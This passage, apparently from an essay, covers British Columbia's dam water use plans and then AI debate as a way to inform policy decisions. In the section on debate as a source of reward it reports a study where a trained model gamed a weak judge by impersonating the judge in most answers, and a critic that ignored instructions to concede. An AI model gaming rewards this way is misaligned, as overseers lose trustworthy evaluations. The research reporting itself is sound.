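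This is encouraging, but it is only one result on a question with two main answers, so a guess would have had an even chance of being right. The biologists' more detailed predictions were less accurate. They expected the released water to make the river colder in summer and slow fish growth, but the river did not become colder in summer, and fish were somewhat heavier when summer flows were high.

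The total also hid differences between species. Rainbow trout accounted for most of the fish, and both trout and coho salmon numbers fell sharply during the very high flows. Chinook salmon, which are important to First Nations, had already declined during the first trial at 3 m³/s, and they stayed scarce. The dam's water was warmer than the river in autumn and winter, which probably made Chinook eggs develop too fast, so the young emerged too early. The release with the best total was therefore bad for one of the species people valued most. Adding the species together by weight was a value judgment, because it treated a kilogram of trout as equal to a kilogram of Chinook.

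When the release returned to 6 m³/s in 2019, the fish did not recover to their earlier level under the same release. The high flows may have reduced the number of adult trout that returned to spawn, or changed the river in some other way. The researchers couldn't check the first explanation because they had no counts of adult trout. Poor access also kept them from sampling the lowest 19 kilometres of the river, though they expect fish there responded much like those in the next stretch upstream.

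### The plan without a consensus

The plan for the Cheakamus River, north of Vancouver, was the exception among the 23. Its committee met 25 times between 1999 and 2002, and by the end its 16 remaining members were evenly divided.

They disagreed about the attribute for fish. Eight members thought its performance measures didn't take proper account of the side channels that the federal fisheries department had dug to provide extra habitat. They wanted to keep the relatively high releases that BC Hydro was making under a temporary order, and to monitor the river for another three to five years. The other eight included the representatives of BC Hydro, the fisheries department and the provincial energy ministry. This group accepted the measures, on which lower releases did better, and argued that the side channels would still work with lower releases because their designers had planned for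 low water.

More monitoring could have shown how well the channels worked at lower releases. But the committee also had to agree on what counted as fish habitat, and that question came up only after members had agreed on the measures and specialists had used them to compare options. Mattison and colleagues write that BC Hydro based its plan on the majority view, although they also report that neither side had a majority.

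A second difficulty was that commercial rafters refused to endorse the plan. Their industry had no representative on the committee at the start, and the rafters who joined late had missed the discussions of how to balance different uses of the river. The comptroller held three public hearings and recommended a higher minimum flow in July and August to help the rafters. In response to concerns from the Squamish Nation, he also shortened the time before the plan's first review from 20 years to five.

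The final plan left less water in the river than the temporary order had, which allowed extra electricity generation worth about $7 million a year. Early monitoring found no improvement in the rainbow trout, but the plan was hard to judge because a train derailment in 2005 had spilled 40,000 litres of caustic soda into the river and killed many fish.

### What people thought of the process

For *Negotiating restoration* (1999), Vanderwal interviewed people who had worked on the first Alouette plan. The process had brought together a wide range of people and shared important information with them, and BC Hydro had carried out the plan once they agreed on it. But the organisers had overlooked existing community groups, shown too little sensitivity to cultural differences, and resisted involving the public in technical studies. The committee also had few ways to answer to the wider public. BC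 Hydro began a second Alouette plan in 2005, and the comptroller put it into effect in 2009 (Leake and Hall, *Alouette Water Use Plan Monitoring Program Synthesis Report*, 2019).

The resistance to public involvement in technical studies is a problem for structured decision making, which assigns those studies to specialists. Residents often have relevant knowledge of a river, and they have less reason to trust estimates they did not help produce. On the Bridge River, the technical committee that oversaw the fish estimates included local and First Nations experts as well as government scientists.

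*Evaluating the Outcome of the Cheakamus River Water Use Plan* (Price, 2024) compares BC Hydro's documents with interviews with participants. Judging by the documents, BC Hydro had met the plan's objectives and included a diverse group of people. The participants were less willing to call the plan a success. They valued the quality of the information and the Squamish Nation's growing role, but also mentioned poor communication, unfinished work and distrust. Price concludes that the process was neither an outright success nor an outright failure.

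The committees could discuss how BC Hydro should run a dam from then on, but not the land it had flooded, the people it had displaced or the fisheries it had destroyed, which mattered most to many First Nations. The province left those grievances to separate negotiations. The St'át'imc attended some meetings of the Bridge River committee as observers while negotiating with BC Hydro over past harms. They reached a settlement in 2011, and the Bridge River plan took effect only that year, almost a decade after the committee had agreed on it. Estimates of how different water releases would affect fish could not have settled that dispute, because it was about what the province and BC Hydro owed for past harms.

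A 2004 assessment of seven plans, cited by Mattison and colleagues, found that the recommended flows were usually better for fish than the existing ones but not always the best available. It also found that First Nations with doubts about the process mostly did not block agreement, because they saw the plans as improvements. Linda Nowlan worked on both the assessment and the later history. A consensus therefore showed that everyone preferred a plan to carrying on as before, which is much easier to achieve than agreement on the best plan.

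It is also hard to know how much of the agreement came from structured decision making, because nobody ran comparable committees without it. Agreement may have been easier because BC Hydro was receiving compensation and wanted to avoid more court cases, and because the old operating rules had protected fish so little that many changes would have been improvements.

### The plans under review

Each plan set a date for its review, but many reviews have started late. The Cheakamus review was due in 2011. BC Hydro and the plan's monitoring committee then agreed to continue the studies for five more years, and BC Hydro's *Cheakamus Water Use Plan* page lists a public information session in 2021. The Seven Mile review was due in 2016, and BC Hydro held an open house for it in May 2026, according to its *Seven Mile Water Use Plan Order Review* (2026).

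The Coquitlam plan is also under review, about five years later than scheduled. BC Hydro's *Coquitlam-Buntzen WUPOR-AFA Update* (2026) describes a new committee that began meeting in March 2026 and hopes to agree on recommendations by mid-to-late 2027. The committee will ask whether the changes ordered in 2005 brought the benefits the first committee expected.

BC Hydro is running this review with the kʷikʷəƛ̓əm (Kwikwetlem) First Nation, which has a larger role than First Nations had in the first round. In May 2026 the Nation took committee members on a tour of the watershed and explained how the dam had affected its culture. But the review covers only how BC Hydro operates the dam, not changes to its structure, so the committee can't recommend a fish ladder, which some members of the first committee had hoped would let sockeye salmon return to the lake.

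## Running an AI policy debate with facts and values judged separately

The committees in British Columbia depended on biologists to tell them how fish would respond to more water. People judging an AI policy debate would depend similarly on the debaters, except that debaters argue to win. Researchers have run several experiments on whether listening to debaters brings a judge closer to the truth, but nearly all used questions with known answers.

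### What the experiments have tested

In some early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker ones answer correctly in this setup. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat a judge working alone when everyone had the same information, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Policy debates are usually closer to the second case, since most of the evidence is public.

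Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people who already had strong opinions. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then questioned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as they argued opposite sides for three rounds, and then answered again. In other sessions, a single copy argued for one side, chosen so that it was correct about half of the time. Researchers call this consultancy and use it as a baseline.

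The experiment by Carro and colleagues, from October 2026, involved 507 people and several AI models weaker than the debaters. It covered 100 points about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. For each point, the researchers wrote one true and one false statement, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended them in turns of up to 100 words. These are the percentages of right answers in the two experiments:

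| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream people | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical people | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Not given | Not given |

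In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultants misled them. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. A council deciding whether to hold a debate should care more about the gain over judges' first opinions, which was 7 points.

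People gained more in the later study, 16 points, but they started below 50%, so they would also have improved by tossing a coin. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Combining the judges' answers in a vote that gave confident judges more weight produced a more convincing result of 65.3%.

The results for AI judges matter because a model would usually replace the human judge in training. Whether debate helps an AI judge seems to depend heavily on the model. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, though the fall could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than that of the people themselves.

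In the taxi decision, a debate that is right 70% of the time is worth as much to Dora as preventing about seven injuries a year. If the debate is right only 57.6% of the time, it is worth as much as preventing about one.

### Debate as a source of reward

Two other studies from 2026 used AI judges to test debate as a way of training models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose solutions a computer can check. One copy of a model proposed a solution, a second copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

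The critic made the judge's marks substantially more accurate than consultancy did in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its presence made the judge check less. One of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Later rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's first statement.

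Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of marks that could serve as rewards, but did not train a model on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) described training a model on such marks at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems. When a weaker model judged solutions without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Adding a critic largely prevented this. With the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy with the critic then stayed near its peak.

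The critic needed a word limit, though, because in early runs it won nearly every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers only to measure the results, so the training method could in principle run without those answers. But they warn that it may work differently on value judgments, where a judge could find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one.

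*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had models debate subjective questions, which have no known answer, before judges with assigned personas. The models preferred to defend the side the judge was likely to favour, even when they had favoured the other side before the debate, and the second speaker had an advantage. Such an experiment can measure which debater persuades the judge, but not whether the judge should have been persuaded.

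### What the theory needs from the judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed argument that debate could make an AI system safe, also excludes questions that involve value judgments. It describes a system that does research inside an AI company, learns honesty through debate, and handles only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research.

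Part of the reason is that the argument depends on people having little systematic bias on the questions being judged. Random mistakes by human judges should cancel out over many rounds of training, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake that people make repeatedly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says in a post on the sketch that moral and emotional biases are probably less common in AI research than elsewhere. It still expects good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure, and suggests letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be wrong.

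Even occasional mistakes by the judge could matter more than this implies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats the debaters as learners who see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. For any number d above 1, the paper constructs a problem on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, they can force every learner into a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the best learner can limit the effect of k wrong labels to about k mistakes, plus a smaller correction. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how often real training resembles them.

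Separating facts from values would turn part of a policy debate into the kind of question the sketch allows. It would not make the judges unbiased, since people can be as stubborn about factual questions, such as those about COVID-19, as about moral ones. But an organiser could test the judges' bias on factual questions with known answers.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that relies on the judge in a different way. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. The other, Bob, may object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat this until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

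Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most published papers support it, and Alice says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as supporting it. So Bob has at least one chance in four of catching her by picking one of her supporting papers at random. If she says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob can object. With two rounds of splitting and a one-in-four chance in each, a false claim has at least one chance in 16 of being exposed. Running the debate 72 times raises this to about 99%.

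Li and colleagues model human judgment as a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. They assume that its answer to the final small claim is correct and depends only on the question, not on what the judge heard earlier in the debate. The model therefore excludes judges whose values shift as they listen. It also has no way to separate a factual claim, such as "this study counted 40 injuries", from a value judgment, such as "40 injuries are acceptable", because the box returns a yes or no to either.

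They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on this class of problems, so further progress would require relaxing that assumption. Asking a judge for her probabilities and values separately would relax it slightly, but nobody has shown that this leads to a stronger protocol.

### A debate on two tracks

A city could divide up the taxi debate as decision analysis does, with one group of people judging the facts and another setting the weights. Each part of this procedure has had some testing, but nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole.

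| Step | Who acts | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on options and objectives | The council and residents, with an analyst | The options, and a scale and range for each objective |
| Choose factual claims and debate them | The analyst chooses, AI debaters argue, and a panel of fact judges listens | The transcripts, and each judge's probability before and after |
| Set weights | Residents who have not heard the debate | Each resident's trade-offs, any changes, and the reasons for them |
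| Compute the ranking | Anyone with the published spreadsheet | The formula and every input |
| Show what would reverse it | The analyst | The probability and the weights at which the ranking changes |

The debaters can suggest options or objectives that people have missed, but the council decides which ones to list. Human experts usually come to a dispute with a known position, whereas the organiser can assign AI debaters their sides at random after the council has closed the list. This gives the debaters less reason to slant their suggestions.

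**The factual debate.** The analyst uses residents' provisional trade-offs to find the claims that could change the choice. Few of these will be facts anyone can look up. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed hundreds of expert conversations about AI risk, found that opposing sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and causation, and rarely about current facts. The claim for debate might therefore be that, over their first two years in this city, driverless taxis would injure fewer people per million kilometres than human drivers do.

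AI debaters can repeat a debate without getting tired or remembering what they said last time. The organiser could run 20 debates on the same claim, swap the order of speakers in half of them, and give each to a different judge. If the judges' probabilities ranged from 10% to 80%, the council would learn that the result depended heavily on the particular exchange or judge. In the COVID-19 experiment a session took about 11 minutes, so judging 20 would take less than four hours. AI debaters can also quickly produce more text than anyone will check, so the organiser should limit the length of each turn, as the experimenters did.

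Repeating the process with copies of the same model would not expose a mistake that every copy makes. Using models from different developers may help, but perhaps not much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the best judges made mostly the same mistakes.

Training to win also limits what instructions can achieve. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws. By the end of training it rarely conceded, and it argued much like a critic they had told to attack. A human expert may stop arguing for her side if an analyst asks, but a debater trained on thousands of wins and losses may not. A debater's own probability should therefore count only as far as its record on seed questions justifies, and the fact judges should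 check its evidence instead of summarising it.

The judges then have to state a probability, which most debate experiments have not asked for. Rahman and colleagues did ask people to rate their confidence in each answer, and the ratings given after a debate had a Brier score of 0.231 (lower is better). Someone who was right 70% of the time would have scored 0.21 by saying "70%" every time. A confidence rating may not mean quite the same as a probability to the person who gives it. The organiser should therefore let judges practise on questions with known answers and see their scores.

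The judges should also give their probabilities before they talk to one another. In the October experiment, discussion among human judges after the debate did not improve their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues had copies of one AI model deliberate, copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

To set the weights, residents look at the objectives and their ranges, then say how many injuries a year they would accept in exchange for the new transport. They don't need the fact judges' probability for this, because the trade-off doesn't depend on how likely the injuries are.

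An AI system could still help residents think. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER, in which an agent argues from values opposed to the user's. The agent is instructed to clarify the user's values rather than win, and to work out whether a disagreement is about cause and effect or about which commitments come first. If the agent found that a resident's weighting rested on a factual belief, the analyst could send that belief to the track that judges facts. But an agent that talks to every resident in private could influence a whole city in a way no human facilitator could. The organiser should therefore keep the conversations and record each resident's trade-offs before and after them.

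*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) simulates a policy council in which three AI agents each defend an option and criticise the others from an assigned set of values, such as a concern for security. The evaluators receive all of their arguments together. This design brings out objections that a neutral analyst might miss, but it also mixes the factual and value arguments that the two tracks would keep apart.

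**The ranking and what would reverse it.** Suppose the fact judges' average probability that the taxis would be safer is 45%, and 50 residents have set weights. By the earlier rule, permitting the taxis is better for a resident if her weight on injuries is below 1/(1.6 − p). With invented weights for the residents, the council might receive this:

| Chance that the taxis are safer | Permitting is better for weights on injuries below | Residents for whom it is better |
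|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.74 | 16 of 50 |
| 35% | 0.80 | 24 of 50 |
| 45% | 0.87 | 33 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.95 | 45 of 50 |

At a probability of 45%, permitting the taxis is the better option for 33 residents. If the 26th-lowest weight is 0.81, permitting them keeps a majority until the probability falls to about 37%. The analyst would also report how many of the fact judges put the probability below that figure. If two of seven did, the council would know that a respectable minority view of the facts would reverse the result. The majority would also disappear if eight of the 33 residents raised their weights above 0.87.

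These counts use one probability for everyone, so they avoid the conflict between averaging and unanimity that can arise in panels of judges. A resident who doesn't trust the fact judges can look up her own probability in the table. The council still decides, and may have reasons the formula leaves out, but it would have to say which number it rejected or what was missing.

### Language models as decision analysts

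A procedure like this takes a lot of an analyst's time, and researchers have begun to test how much of the work a language model can do. Simon and Siebert asked generative AI for sets of objectives that organisations or policymakers could use. Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets were poor. They left out important concerns, included inessential ones and contained overlaps that could lead to double counting, often because the models listed means objectives even when told not to.

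The models did better after reasoning step by step and revising in response to expert criticism. According to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, Keeney looked at two of the AI-generated lists of objectives for the study and thought they were better than most individuals could write. But he would not have used either for a serious analysis, because they included more than fundamental objectives.

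Other systems build more of the analysis. *LAMDA* turns a written description of a problem into an influence diagram, which shows how decisions, uncertain events and values affect one another, then checks the diagram and regenerates faulty parts. *Doc2AHP* (2026) uses a collection of documents to produce a hierarchy of criteria and the pairwise comparisons that the analytic hierarchy process uses to calculate weights. Those weights reflect the documents and the model rather than the priorities of the people affected by the decision.

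*CritLens* (2026) objects that such systems tend to assume the generated model is good enough to use. It treats the model as a first draft, in which people look for missing criteria and delete ones the AI made up. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) similarly proposes "starter" models for the public to revise in climate policy, but would allow their use with little revision when time is very short.

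Weights are harder to delegate. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) has a language model read what a person says she wants, turn it into weights on attributes such as price and battery life, pick the best item, and then refine the weights. Whether this works depends on how well the model can answer as she would.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that models' estimates of what people would pay did not fit any single utility function. To be consistent, a model that estimates a person would pay £50 for one item and £30 for another should also estimate that she would pay £20 to exchange the second for the first. People give inconsistent answers too, but an analyst can show a resident the conflict and ask what she meant.

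Weights estimated by asking people directly also contain errors. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) used a series of questions to estimate each participant's weights in an additive utility function, then asked ten more questions chosen at random. The estimated functions predicted 75.8% of the new answers, with no margin allowed for near ties. The analyst in the taxi debate should therefore treat each resident's weight as a range.

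A city might also want a model to apply the weights, for example to recommend what to do as new accident figures arrive. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check whether it would do this consistently. The researchers gave models the same decision in three forms: act if the probability is above 33%, act given that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at two to one. An expected-utility maximiser would act in the same cases each time. A model that didn't would be responding to the wording, and the city should use the spreadsheet instead.

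### Whether a factual verdict changes the weights

Even when a judge is asked about facts and values separately, her answer to the first question may influence her answer to the second. A judge who has just decided that driverless taxis are dangerous may say that injuries matter more to her than she would have said before. Her two answers would support each other, and she would probably feel that she had only become clearer about the issue. If the factual verdict changes the weights, the analyst will count the same argument twice, once in the probability and once in the weight.

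*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) provides the closest evidence. Participants faced a decision that set personal advancement against commitments to someone close. They discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to act as a thinking partner. A control group read a fixed list of AI-written considerations and could not reply. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. An AI system can therefore influence values even without being told to argue for a side, but the experiment didn't test whether a conclusion about facts has the same effect.

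Researchers could test this directly by inventing a city and writing two debates about its taxis, equal in length and quality. One debate's evidence would point to a 20% chance that the taxis are safer, and the other's to a 70% chance. The researchers would randomly assign each person to read one debate, ask for a probability, and then ask how many injuries a year the new transport would be worth. Both groups would see the same range of injuries and the same description of what a serious injury involves. The factual verdict is no reason for either group to change its trade-off, so a consistent difference between the groups would mean that the verdict had affected the weights.

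Half of the people in each group should read a version that adds accounts of individual victims and passengers. This would separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of vivid stories.

Even a small effect, such as a rise in a judge's weight on injuries from 0.80 to 0.85, would raise the probability at which she would permit the taxis from 35% to 42%, enough to reverse Dora's choice. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 0.15, the researchers would need about 140 people for each verdict to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

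They could also ask half of the participants for their trade-off before the debate, to see whether stating it early prevents the shift. Detecting a change of 0.05 in the size of the effect would take about four times as many people, roughly 1,100 in all. If stating the trade-off early worked, one panel could judge both the facts and the values, which would be cheaper and would let people set weights with a better understanding of the problem. If it didn't, the city would need separate panels and have to keep the fact judges' verdict from the residents until the residents had set their weights.
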